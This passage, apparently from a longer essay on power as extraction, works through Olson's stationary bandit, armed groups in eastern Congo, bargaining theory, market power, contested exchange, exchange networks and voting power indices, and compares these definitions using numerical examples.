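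Olson's general rule is that a ruler gains by seizing any asset that is worth more than the taxes it will yield during his remaining time in power. An absolute ruler can promise not to do this, but no court can enforce his promise, so his subjects may invest too little even if he intends to be patient. Olson admits that his basic model is "somewhat too sanguine" for this reason. He suggests that hereditary monarchy was common partly because a king who cares about his heirs takes a longer view. But he also says that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

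The ruler has to take less if producers would do better by leaving. At a rate of t, they together keep 100(1 − t)², which is 25 when t is 1/2. If they could get 36 elsewhere after paying for the move, the ruler would have to lower the rate to 0.4 and would collect 24. If they could get 64, he could set a rate of at most 0.2 and would collect 16. An outside option worth less than 25 makes no difference, because he already leaves them that much. Owners of capital can often leave more easily than farmers, and Olson notes that capital flees dictatorships for stable democracies even though it earns only modest returns there.

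### Armed groups in eastern Congo

People can also limit extraction by hiding what they produce. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) studied this in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government has lost control of large areas. Militias, foreign-backed groups and members of the national army acting on their own tax people there illegally. He counts an armed group as a stationary bandit if it holds a monopoly of violence in a village or at a mine. Ten surveyors interviewed local people to reconstruct the yearly history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 onwards.

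The study compares coltan and gold. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs about 20 kilos a day, and porters carry it out in sacks that a tax collector can easily see. A gold miner finds between 1 and 10 grams a day and can hide it. In 2000, the price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilo as processors rushed to buy it before the release of the PlayStation 2. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Events outside Congo caused both increases, so as the amount worth taking changed, Sánchez de la Sierra could compare places that had each mineral with places that didn't.

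The coltan boom first led to violence, and the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. But armed groups also settled at the mines, where they taxed the ore as it left and provided protection. A doubling of the US coltan price raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near the airstrips that traders use to export the ore.

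When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. A doubling of the gold price raised an index of control and protection there by 0.33 standard deviations. The groups sold permits to work in the mines and taxed village food markets. These effects are modest, but they fit the model if we interpret t as a share of the output that the ruler can find. A richer territory attracts a stationary bandit only if he can tax it.

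### Whether the villagers gained

Olson's argument implies that people should be better off under a secure stationary bandit than under disorder. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index based on cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Compared with having no stationary bandit, the index was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled the village and 0.32 higher when army members did. It was no higher under groups that represented foreign interests.

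Armed groups may choose villages that are already doing well, so Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement under which many groups withdrew. He compared villages that those groups had controlled in 2002 with villages that had no stationary bandit that year. By this method, the presence of a militia raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations, while the main foreign-backed group had no clear effect.

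Sánchez de la Sierra explains the difference by the groups' goals. In his model, an armed group cares about both its own revenue and the population's welfare, and he assumes that militias and the army give more weight to welfare. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Regional militias account for most of the militia effect, yet households regarded them as legitimate in only 20% of the cases where they controlled a village, close to the 17% for foreign-backed groups. The figure for village militias, which villagers formed themselves, was 75%, but he finds no significant gain from their control. He suggests that they were too weak to protect people well. The data also depend on people's memories, sometimes of events almost twenty years earlier.

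Later research in the same region tested the effect of a short horizon. *On the Ends of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues) examines an international military operation that permanently stopped armed groups from taxing certain villages. The groups then violently robbed the people they had taxed and protected. A later version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues), concludes that the state had inadvertently encouraged this plunder. The operation removed the groups' reason for restraint but left them able to steal, so weakening a ruler's hold on a territory can make him take more.

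### Rulers who want more than revenue

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones (*Are stationary bandits better?*, Marginal Revolution, 2006). He objects that Olson treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising firm, and doesn't think this describes rulers such as Stalin and Mao.

Olson had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that the main harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and gave the Soviet Union as an example. A dictator who wants tanks instead of palaces still needs revenue, so he has a reason to keep his subjects productive. But this reply is only about how rulers spend their revenue, so it doesn't cover a ruler who would give up some revenue for more control.

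Such a ruler can greatly harm his subjects while losing little revenue. Suppose he fears that they would have the means to revolt if they kept more than 16 units. He raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.6, and output falls from 50 to 40. He collects 24 instead of 25, while they keep 16 instead of 25. Raising the rate slightly above the revenue-maximising level loses him little revenue, so even a weak political motive can override his interest in their output.

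Olson also rejected the phrase "predatory state". He argued that a stationary bandit is more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle than a wolf hunting elk. The comparison explains why a ruler protects his subjects, but a rancher also slaughters cattle when they are worth more dead than alive. Olson's own rule about seizing assets similarly implies that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has reason to seize his subjects' assets.

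Another objection is that people sometimes set up their own protection, as the Congolese villagers did when they formed militias. Olson accepted that small groups can do this and denied only that large populations can. The two accounts may be compatible, since a group can start by agreement and later rule people who never agreed to it. The Congolese regional militias often began as village militias and then took control of other places.

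### The ability to take and the amount taken

All the rulers in the table have the same ability to take, because each could set any rate he liked, but they extract 25, 22.2 and nothing. The nine competing bandits take 90% of output although none controls the territory. A high rate of extraction can therefore be a sign of insecure power. A low rate can mean that the ruler owns much of the economy, or that people can leave or hide their output.

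A historical comparison shows the same gap. Ma and Rubin (2017) point out that Qing China collected less tax than Western Europe, although its rulers were more absolutist and had stronger rights over property and people. Ranking these governments by revenue would therefore put the more absolutist rulers lower. (Their working paper shares its title with Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power*.)

Even when the amount collected is known, the producers' loss depends on the baseline. Under a ruler who takes half, they keep 25. That is 24 more than the 1 they kept under the nine bandits, but 75 less than the 100 they would keep if nobody took anything. The ruler receives 25 of that 75, and the other 50 is never produced.

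### The inequality extraction ratio

Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, propose a way to measure how much elites took in past societies. They start from the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has all of it. A society can't survive at a Gini of 1, because everyone else would starve. If all but a tiny elite live at subsistence, and average income is α times the subsistence level, the highest possible Gini is

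G* = (α − 1)/α.

The inequality extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by G*, the highest Gini possible if everyone receives at least a subsistence income. When average income is twice subsistence, for example, half of all income is surplus and G* is 0.5. For England and Wales in 1688, Milanovic and colleagues use a contemporary list of 31 social classes and their incomes. Average income was 4.7 times subsistence, so G* was 0.79. The actual Gini was 0.45, which gives a ratio of 57%.

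Across 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to British India in 1947, the average ratio was 77%. For modern countries in roughly the same territories, it was 44%, although the average Gini had fallen only from 0.46 to 0.41. Most of the decline in the ratio is due to economic growth, which raises the maximum possible inequality. Milanovic and colleagues think the ratio may be more informative about power and conflict than the Gini is. They also suggest that an elite might leave part of the surplus untouched for reasons such as the risk of rebellion and the cost of policing. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that the elite was weak or generous.

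The estimates are rough, and they assume that a person needs $300 a year to subsist, in 1990 international dollars. With the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure of $400, the ratio for England and Wales in 1688 would be about 63% instead of 57%. In Mughal India in 1750 the ratio was 113%, which should be impossible to sustain. Milanovic and colleagues suggest that either the data are wrong or some people temporarily lived below subsistence.

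A researcher also can't tell from the ratio how the elite got its income. Suppose the producers in the earlier example need 10 units to subsist, and the ruler is a tiny elite. If he owns no property, he extracts 25 of the 50 units produced. The surplus is 40, so the ratio is 25/40, or about 63%. If he owns half of private income, he extracts nothing and earns 50 of the 100 units produced. The surplus is 90, so the ratio is about 56%. The two ratios are close, although the first ruler sets the rate that maximises his revenue and the second lives entirely on income from his property. To decide whether that property income is also extraction, a researcher would need to know how he acquired the property and what the people who work on it could earn elsewhere.

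## Extraction through bargaining and markets

A landlord, an employer or a monopolist can get most of the gain from a deal without seizing anything, and the other side may still be better off than with no deal. Bargaining theorists try to explain why the weaker side accepts such terms.

### How two people split 100

Suppose Ann and Ben can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, Ann gets 20 and Ben gets nothing. These amounts are their outside options. Both gain from any split that gives Ann more than 20 and leaves Ben something, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which split they agree on. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, economists attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability" until John Nash proposed a definite solution in 1950.

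Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. A common extension gives each side a weight. In the notation of Miklánek's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, the split maximises

(u_a − d_a)^τ × (u_b − d_b)^(1−τ),

where u_a and u_b are the payoffs from the deal, d_a and d_b are the outside options, and τ is Ann's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. If both care only about their average income, each gets their outside option back and they divide the remainder in proportion to their weights. Here the remainder is 80, so with equal weights Ann gets 60 and Ben gets 40.

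Ann would get 80 if her weight were 3/4, or if the weights were equal and her outside option were 60. An observer who sees only the final split therefore can't tell whether Ann has a better outside option or a larger weight.

Fear of failure also weakens a bargainer. Suppose both outside options are zero, the weights are equal and Ben's utility is the square root of his money. Ben then gets only a third of the 100, because he would rather settle for less than risk getting nothing.

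### The advantage of being able to wait

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) provides a model of bargaining that explains the weight τ. Two players take turns proposing a split, which the other player either accepts or answers with a counter-offer in the next round. Players value a payoff less the later they receive it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player values 100 in the next round as much as 90 now.

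Suppose whoever proposes can expect to keep x. If Ben refuses Ann's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x to him now. Ann therefore has to offer him 0.9x and keeps the rest, so x = 100 − 0.9x and x is about 52.6. Ben accepts the other 47.4 immediately. If the discount factors are δ1 for the first proposer and δ2 for the other player, the first proposer's share is

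(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

If Ann's factor stays at 0.9 and Ben's falls to 0.8, she gets 71.4. If the two factors are swapped, she gets 35.7, even though she still proposes first. When offers follow each other very quickly, it no longer matters who starts, and someone who discounts the future at 5% a year gets twice as much as an opponent who discounts it at 10%. Adam Smith made a similar point about wage disputes in 1776, when he wrote that a master could live for a year or two on what he had already acquired, while many workmen could not last a week without work.

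*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the result of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to reach a quick agreement becomes negligible. The bargainers' patience can therefore determine the weight in the formula.

The result is much more extreme if each round costs the players a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the prize. Suppose Ann proposes first, and each round of delay costs her 1 and Ben 2. Rubinstein proved that she then gets the whole prize of 100. If the costs are swapped, she gets 1. A modeller who chose fixed costs for convenience would therefore conclude that a trivial difference in those costs gives one player the power to take nearly everything.

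### Outside options that change nothing

The 60–40 split assumes that Ann gets 20 if the talks fail. If she can instead choose to leave and take the 20, Ben has no reason to pay her more because of it, since he knows she won't give up the roughly 50 she would get by staying. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, such an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the player would get by continuing to bargain, in which case the player gets exactly its value.

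The table compares the two treatments for equally patient players who exchange offers quickly. Ben's outside option is zero throughout.

| Ann's outside option | Ann's share if chance may end the talks | Ann's share if she decides whether to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

The middle column applies when both sides fear that an outside event will end the negotiations more than they dislike waiting. In a strike, d_a and d_b should be what each side receives while the strike lasts. A strike fund can therefore raise the eventual wage even when the offer of a worse job elsewhere would not.

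The outcome also depends on when Ann can leave. In the table, she can leave only after refusing an offer from Ben, so he always has a chance to keep her. If she can instead leave as soon as he refuses her offer, as when someone hangs up the telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them Ben believes her threat to leave if he refuses.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two treatments in *An outside option experiment* and found that the right-hand column's logic predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional use of Nash's formula. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied patience, outside options, the risk of breakdown and who moved first, and their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicts, and many deals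 were inefficient. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. The models seem better at predicting which changes help a bargainer than at predicting the exact split.

### Commitments and threats

If Ann could bind herself to refuse anything below 90, Ben would do best to accept 10. But Ben could bind himself in the same way. Binmore and colleagues point out that any pair of commitments that adds up to 100 is a Nash equilibrium, so the ability to commit doesn't by itself determine who benefits. They share Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often make such commitments convincingly, since it is hard to stand by a "final offer" after announcing it.

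Small differences in the rules can reverse the first proposer's advantage. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As that cost approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the advantage passes to the other player. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 47.4 percent of the surplus, compared with 52.6 percent without commitment.

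A player can also gain by committing to make disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 20 if the talks fail, so they split the 100 equally. If Ann can credibly threaten to destroy Ben's 20, Nash's formula gives her 60, so she gains 10 without carrying out the threat. Nash modelled this in 1953 as a game in which both players first choose binding threats and then bargain.

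### Competition on one side of the market

When buyers compete, a seller may be able to extract the gains from trade without patience or threats. Suppose she owns an object that is worth nothing to her and 100 to each of two buyers. If one buyer offers 90, the other will offer 91, and the bidding stops only at 100, so the seller gets the whole gain. If the object is worth 150 to one buyer and 100 to the other, the first buyer gets it at a price between 100 and 150.

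Economists measure a seller's market power by comparing prices with costs. The Lerner index is the gap between the price P and the marginal cost MC, which is the cost of making one more unit, as a fraction of the price:

L = (P − MC) / P.

The Lerner index is zero under perfect competition. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at price P, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competing sellers would charge 20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist charges 60 and sells 40, so her Lerner index is (60 − 20)/60, or about 0.67. Her customers are 2,400 worse off than under competition. She gets 1,600 of that as profit, and the other 800 is lost because 40 units that customers value above their cost are no longer made. Like Olson's ruler, she takes more for herself by reducing the total surplus.

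In 2020, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of listed US companies had risen from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. This is equivalent to a rise in the Lerner index from 0.17 to 0.38. The equivalent measure for employers is the wage markdown, which compares pay with what the last worker adds to revenue. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in 2022 that workers at the average US manufacturing plant received 65 cents of the last dollar they generated.

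Economists dispute these figures because companies don't report marginal costs, so researchers must infer them from accounts. James Traina objected that the markup estimates leave out spending on marketing and management, and found a much smaller rise when he included it. In 2021, Steve Bond and three co-authors showed that the usual method can't identify markups at all if researchers know a company's revenue but not its prices and quantities separately.

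Even an exact Lerner index would not measure extraction. A computer program that costs millions to write and nothing to copy has an index of 1 at any positive price, even if its maker loses money. If the program would not exist unless customers paid that price, comparing the price with a marginal cost of zero is a poor way to measure what the maker has taken from them.

### The threat of dismissal

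Bowles and Gintis argue that employers have power even when many of them compete for workers. An employer can buy an hour of someone's time, but no court can enforce a promise to work hard. Bowles and Gintis call this a contested exchange, because the two sides continue to struggle over what the buyer will get even after they sign the contract.

Suppose a worker would have 30 a week without a job. She produces 60 a week if she works hard, and she needs 10 to compensate her for the effort. With an enforceable contract, an employer could hire her for 40. Without one, he pays her more and threatens to dismiss her if he catches her slacking. Suppose he notices a week's slacking with probability 1/4, and a dismissed worker needs 20 weeks to find a similar job. At a wage of 42, after allowing for her effort, the job is worth 2 a week more to her than unemployment, so dismissal would cost her 40.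 Slacking for a week saves her effort worth 10 and brings an expected loss of 10, so a wage of 42 is just enough to make her work.

The threat of dismissal works only if jobs are scarce. Bowles and Gintis therefore conclude that some people remain unemployed even in competitive equilibrium, and that power belongs to the side that can choose among applicants.

One objection is that workers who want these jobs could pay for them in advance, which would remove the extra 2 and the queue. But many can't afford to, and an employer who holds such a payment has a reason to invent a fault and keep the money.

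In this example the employer has power over the worker's behaviour, yet he pays her 2 a week more than he would if he didn't need the threat. He would prefer an enforceable contract to this power. But he gains if her alternatives get worse. If finding a new job took 40 weeks, a wage of 41 would be enough to make her work, so longer unemployment would transfer 1 a week from her to him without changing output.

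### Dividing points on a network

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defined one person's power over another as equal to the other's dependence on them, which covers all these cases. People depend more on a partner the more they want what the partner provides, and less the more easily they can get it elsewhere. Power is therefore a property of a relationship, and Emerson criticised studies that rank community members from most to least powerful. The weaker side can reduce its disadvantage by wanting less, finding other partners, making itself more valuable to the stronger side, or forming a coalition that cuts off the stronger side's alternatives.

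Emerson, Karen Cook, David Willer and others tested ideas like these in experiments where people divided points. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) describe the standard design in *Social Exchange Networks*. Experimenters assign subjects at random to positions in a network, and connected pairs exchange offers on how to divide a fixed number of points until they agree or time runs out. A pair that fails to agree gets nothing. In most experiments, each person can make only one deal per round.

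*Exchange Networks* (Bonacich, 2011) simulates bargaining among three people in a line, where each connected pair can divide 24 points. The person in the middle can deal with either neighbour but not both, so one neighbour is always left out. People who were left out offer more in the next round, and people who made a deal offer less. The two ends therefore outbid each other, and the middle person's share rises.

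Cook and Toshio Yamagishi, and separately the economist Sharon Rochford, predicted the final split by applying Nash's formula to every pair at once. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) defines each person's outside option in such a "balanced outcome" as the best deal they could get by drawing another partner away from that partner's current deal. In a line of four, suppose the two inner people each get 16 of the 24 they split with their outer neighbours. Either inner person could win over the other by matching that 16, which would leave 8 for herself. Her outside option is therefore 8, and adding half of the remaining 16 gives her 16 again, so the split is balanced.

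David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's 2010 textbook, *Networks, Crowds, and Markets*, reports results for both lines, which the table converts to 24 points.

| Network | Better-placed person's share in theory | Share in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Line of three | 24 | About 20 |
| Line of four | 16 | 14 to 16 |

Sociologists call the line of three a strong-power network, because its structure lets the middle person take nearly everything. In the line of four, a weak-power network, the inner people have an advantage, but nobody has to be left out. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* identifies two features that make strong power more likely: people with only one possible partner, and an absence of triangles, meaning that a person's possible partners can't deal with each other.

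Some networks have no stable outcome. In a triangle, any two people can make a deal and the third gets nothing. If two of them split the points 12 each, the third can offer one of them 13, and whoever is left out can always upset the next deal in the same way. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) gives examples of networks with one balanced outcome, with several and with none, so the theory doesn't always predict a single split.

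*Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) says that balanced outcomes fit the data quite well. But Neuhofer and colleagues report a comparison of ten theories by Willer and Pamela Emanuelson in which Cook and Yamagishi's version came ninth. Willer had helped to develop the theory that came first, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. That theory combines each position's chance of being left out with a measure of resistance to an offer. Emanuelson (2005) explains that it predicts the split at which both sides resist equally, given what each hopes for and what each would be left with if they fail to agree.

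Other experiments show that position alone doesn't determine the division. When Cook and Mary Gillmore let two weak people combine against a strong one, the weak people did so, and the coalition and the strong person divided the points almost equally. Coalitions were more common where the imbalance was greater. *Social Exchange Networks* also describes a 1983 experiment in which Cook and others limited the information subjects had, to reduce the effect of concerns about fairness. The experiment's results may therefore overstate how hard people press an advantage when they can see what their partner gets.

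The form of exchange may also affect how much people use their power. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares binding agreements with favours that people do without knowing whether the other person will return them. The study predicted that people would use their power less when exchanging favours, but the experiment only partly supported its specific predictions.

In trading networks, an intermediary's power depends on whether it lies on every route between buyer and seller. In experiments reported in *Trading in Networks*, Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2014) found that such critical positions help explain prices and how the gains from trade are divided.

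### Whether refusing to trade is a use of power

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard denied that employers have any special power of this kind. In *Power and Market*, he considers a worker whom a large company has dismissed. He argues that the company has only refused to keep exchanging money for labour, and that the worker was equally free to stop. He concludes that "economic power" is simply the right to refuse an exchange, which everyone has.

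Rothbard also imagines that the worker pulls a gun and orders the employer to keep him on. He argues that we must either call the employer's refusal coercion, in which case the worker is defending himself, or accept that the worker is the aggressor and the employer was entitled to refuse.

Emerson's definition can be used to answer Rothbard, though Emerson was not responding to him. Two people can have the same right to refuse, yet lose very different amounts when the other refuses. In the dismissal example, the worker loses 40 if the employer ends the relationship, while the employer loses little if she leaves because he can replace her from the queue of applicants. Her greater dependence gives him power over her, whatever rights each of them has.

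Rothbard's dilemma works only if every use of power justifies force in return. One can think the employer has power over the worker and still think the worker must put down the gun. Some of Emerson's ways to restore balance, such as finding work with another firm, coerce nobody. The dilemma is more serious for someone who wants a law against dismissal, since the state would ultimately use force to enforce it.

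The dependence view also has a weakness, because under it need is enough to create power, even when nothing is extracted. A patient depends completely on the only doctor who can treat her, even if the doctor could charge her a great deal more than the treatment costs but does not.

How much an employer extracts depends on the baseline. Rothbard remarks that without Ford there would be no job at Ford to lose, so his baseline is a world without that employer. By this standard, the employer in the dismissal example extracts nothing, because the worker has 32 a week after the cost of her effort and would have 30 without the job. But the job creates a joint gain of 20 a week, which is the 60 she produces minus the 10 for effort and the 30 she could have had anyway. Compared with an equal split of that gain, which would require a wage of 50, he extracts 8 a week.

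Rothbard's baseline also depends on how the worker's alternatives came about. If someone had used violence to close every other firm in town, her 30 a week would be a result of force, and his principles would require a comparison with what she could have earned before. The landowner's fence, which cut what the farm worker could grow alone from 5 bushels to 1, raises the same issue.

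## Checking the definition against influence, voting power and available options

The main alternatives to extraction as a formal definition of power are influence, voting power and the range of available options. The easiest way to compare them with extraction is to look at cases where they give different results.

### Changing what another person does

In 1957, Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this power as the difference between two probabilities. If Ben works on a Sunday with probability 0.9 when Ann asks him to and 0.2 when she doesn't, her power over him in this matter is 0.7.

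A thief who takes coins from a jar that Ben never opens extracts resources without changing anything Ben does, so under Dahl's definition the thief has no power. If Ben notices the loss and skips dinner, the thief has some power, but its amount depends on the skipped dinner, not on the number of coins taken. Conversely, a teacher who persuades a student to take up chess changes the student's behaviour without taking anything from him.

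John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that Dahl's measure leaves out both what it costs A to influence B and what B would lose by refusing. The amount of Ann's power is 0.7 whether she pays Ben 100 to come in or merely mentions that she could dismiss him, but the second method costs her much less. Harsanyi called B's loss from refusing the strength of A's power. In the earlier dismissal example, the worker's expected loss from slacking for a week was 10, so the strength of her employer's power was 10.

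Including these costs makes influence more like extraction, because we can compare what A pays with what A gets. If Ben's Sunday work is worth 60 to Ann and she pays him 100 for it, she influences him but loses 40. But Harsanyi's account still gives power to the teacher and none to the thief.

*A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) compares Dahl's definition with several later ones. In Pranab Bardhan's game-theoretic definition, A has power over B if A can alter the game, for instance its preferences, strategies or information, so that B's equilibrium outcome changes. The teacher has power in this sense if she can change the student's outcome by changing what the student knows or wants. Whether the thief has it depends on how the modeller sets up the game. If stealing is one of the available moves, the thief plays the game without altering it and so has no power in this sense. If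 the modeller starts from a game without theft and then adds the thief, the thief does have power, because the addition changes the victim's outcome.

Randall Bartlett's definition covers changes in B's welfare as well as in B's decisions, so both the thief and the teacher have power. It may be too broad, because it also gives power to a baker who makes the older baker down the street poorer by opening a better shop, without force or threats.

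De Luca objects that none of these definitions specifies who benefits from the change. He suggests that the powerful agent should benefit, which would exclude the teacher. Samuel Bowles's test for power includes this condition. It requires that A can gain by threatening B with sanctions and that B can't do the same to A. Two equally armed neighbours don't meet that test, although either might win a contest and take what the other has.

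### The same numbers as votes and as wealth

Influence is easier to define in a vote because only two results are possible. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass.

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index based on the orders in which voters can join the "yes" side one at a time. The pivotal voter in each order is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota, and a voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Shareholder 1 is pivotal whenever he joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. Each of the others is pivotal only when she joins second, directly after him. The index is therefore 2/3 for shareholder 1 and 1/6 for each of the others.

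John Banzhaf's index, from 1965, does not depend on the order in which voters join. For each voter, it counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that voter left. The winning coalitions here are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. All three would lose without shareholder 1, only {1, 2} would lose without shareholder 2, and only {1, 3} would lose without shareholder 3. Dividing these counts by their total of five gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

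The indices differ because they weight the other people's votes differently. As De Luca explains, a voter's average chance of being pivotal is proportional to the Banzhaf index if every combination of votes is equally likely. Shareholder 1 decides the result unless both others vote no, so his chance is 3/4, and each of the others has a chance of 1/4. The average chance is proportional to the Shapley–Shubik index if every *number* of yes votes is equally likely. The others are then equally likely to cast zero, one or two yes votes, and shareholder 1 decides the result if they cast one or two, so his chance is 2/3.

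In their 1998 book, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argued that people had used voting power indices to measure two different things. One is power as influence, a voter's chance of affecting the decision, whatever the decision is about. The other is power as a share of a prize that the winning side divides among its members. They thought Banzhaf's approach suited the first and considered the Shapley–Shubik index the most serious candidate for the second.

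Influence over a vote does not always involve extraction. If the shareholders vote on the colour of the company's logo, shareholder 3 may decide the result without taking anything from anyone. A share of a prize is much closer to extraction, because the others cannot have what one person gets.

But the Shapley–Shubik index is a poor guide to what the shareholders would get. Suppose the winners can divide 24 points. Shareholder 1 needs only one partner, so shareholders 2 and 3 can keep outbidding each other until he has nearly everything. He is in the same position as the middle person in the earlier line of three, who got about 20 points in experiments, more than the 16 implied by the index. If shareholders 2 and 3 agreed to act together, however, shareholder 1 could pass nothing without them, and they might get half the points between them.

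The division changes again if the numbers are wealth in Jordan's pillage game, where a coalition's power is its total wealth. Agent 2 can rob agent 3, because 49 is more than 1, which leaves the three agents with 50, 50 and 0. No other allocation in the stable set can be reached.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes or wealth | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
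| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Share of a prize if 2 and 3 outbid each other | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of wealth after pillage | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the vote, 1 vote is as useful as 49 because either completes a majority with the agent who has 50. In the pillage game, the agent with 49 can take what the agent with 1 has. So a modeller who knows only that three agents have "50, 49 and 1 units of power" can't tell who will end up with what.

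### Replacing a player's preferences

Voting indices don't apply to a strike or a family argument. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis (2004)* proposes a broader approach that compares the actual outcome with one the player could have brought about instead. A player's power before the game starts is the expected size of the difference between these two outcomes.

*A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) compares how much the outcome would change if one player wanted something else with how much it would change if every player wanted that same thing.

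For example, Ann and Ben share a house and always set the temperature three quarters of the way from his preference to hers. Both want 18 degrees. If Ann came to want 22, the temperature would rise by 3 degrees, and if both did, it would rise by 4. Ann's power is therefore 3/4, although she takes no resources from Ben. The thief also has power under this approach, because if he had wanted Ben to keep the coins, Ben would still have them without having behaved any differently.

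Görlach and Motz derive their measure from axioms and show that only one function satisfies them. According to De Luca, a player whose preferences never affect the outcome must score zero, and a "local dictator", whose preferences alone determine it, must score one. Another axiom requires the score to stay the same when the modeller adds irrelevant alternatives to the list of preferences considered. The remaining two axioms concern proportionality and games that combine several other games. Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, had shown uniqueness only for two-player games. They used that version to compare how much the European Union's institutions influence its laws.

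The modeller still has to choose which alternative preferences to consider and specify the probability of each outcome under each set of preferences. De Luca criticises the choice of alternative preferences as arbitrary, since Görlach and Motz describe the set as "intentionally vague". The score also does not measure how much is at stake. Someone with sole control of a penny scores one, while someone who shares control of a fortune equally with a rival scores about half that.

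### Helping and harming in the preference space

De Luca instead uses the same set of attitudes in every game. In his preference space, each player has a list of numbers for how much they care about every player's payoff, including their own. A selfish player has 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. A positive number for someone else means she wants to help them, and a negative number means harm. Only the relative sizes matter, so De Luca scales each list, as a vector, to length one.

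Ann's power over Ben is a ratio. The numerator assumes that everyone else is selfish, and is Ben's payoff if Ann cares only about helping him minus his payoff if she cares only about harming him. The denominator is Ben's payoff if everyone, including Ben, cares only about helping him minus his payoff if everyone, including Ben, cares only about harming him.

In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs De Luca uses, Ann and Ben get 2 each if both share and 1 each if both keep. If only one shares, the sharer gets 0 and the other gets 3. A selfish Ben always keeps, so he gets 3 if Ann shares to help him and 1 if she keeps to harm him. If both tried to help Ben, he would get 3, and if both tried to harm him, he would get 0. Ann's power over Ben is therefore (3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. By the same method, Ben's power over his own payoff is only 1/3.

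This ratio does not distinguish the ability to give from the ability to take. Suppose Ben has 10, and Ann can give him up to 90 but can't take anything away. His payoff is 100 if she wants to help him and 10 if she wants to harm him, and nobody else can change it. The ratio is 1, which means she has complete power over his payoff, but she cannot extract any of the 10 he already has. Refusing the gift would count as extraction only if we used a baseline in which he was already entitled to it.

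Influence can also lead to extraction through obedience. In *Power Relations in Game Theory*, De Luca (2023) considers two prisoners who get one year each if both cooperate and five each if both betray. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other gets six years. Suppose prisoner 1 cares equally about both sentences while prisoner 2 is selfish. Prisoner 1 cooperates and prisoner 2 betrays him, so they get six years and zero instead of the five each they would get if both were selfish. Prisoner 2 benefits without making any threat. De Luca takes prisoner 1's preferences as given, so the model doesn't explain how prisoner 2 came to have this advantage.

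An agent can also gain from others' weakness without influencing anything. In the landowner game from De Luca's 2024 paper, peasants choose how many hours to work. The hourly wage is 20 minus the total hours they work, and each peasant values an hour of their own time at 1. Four peasants who act separately work 3.8 hours each at a wage of 4.8, and each gains 14.4. If they acted together, they would work 9.5 hours in total at a wage of 10.5, and each would gain 22.6.

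The landowner wants as much work as possible but makes no decisions in the model. Changing his preferences would not change the outcome, so his counterfactual influence is zero. Yet because the peasants compete instead of acting as a united workforce, he gets 15.2 hours of work instead of 9.5, at less than half the wage. By this comparison, he extracts a great deal through a bargaining position he did nothing to create.

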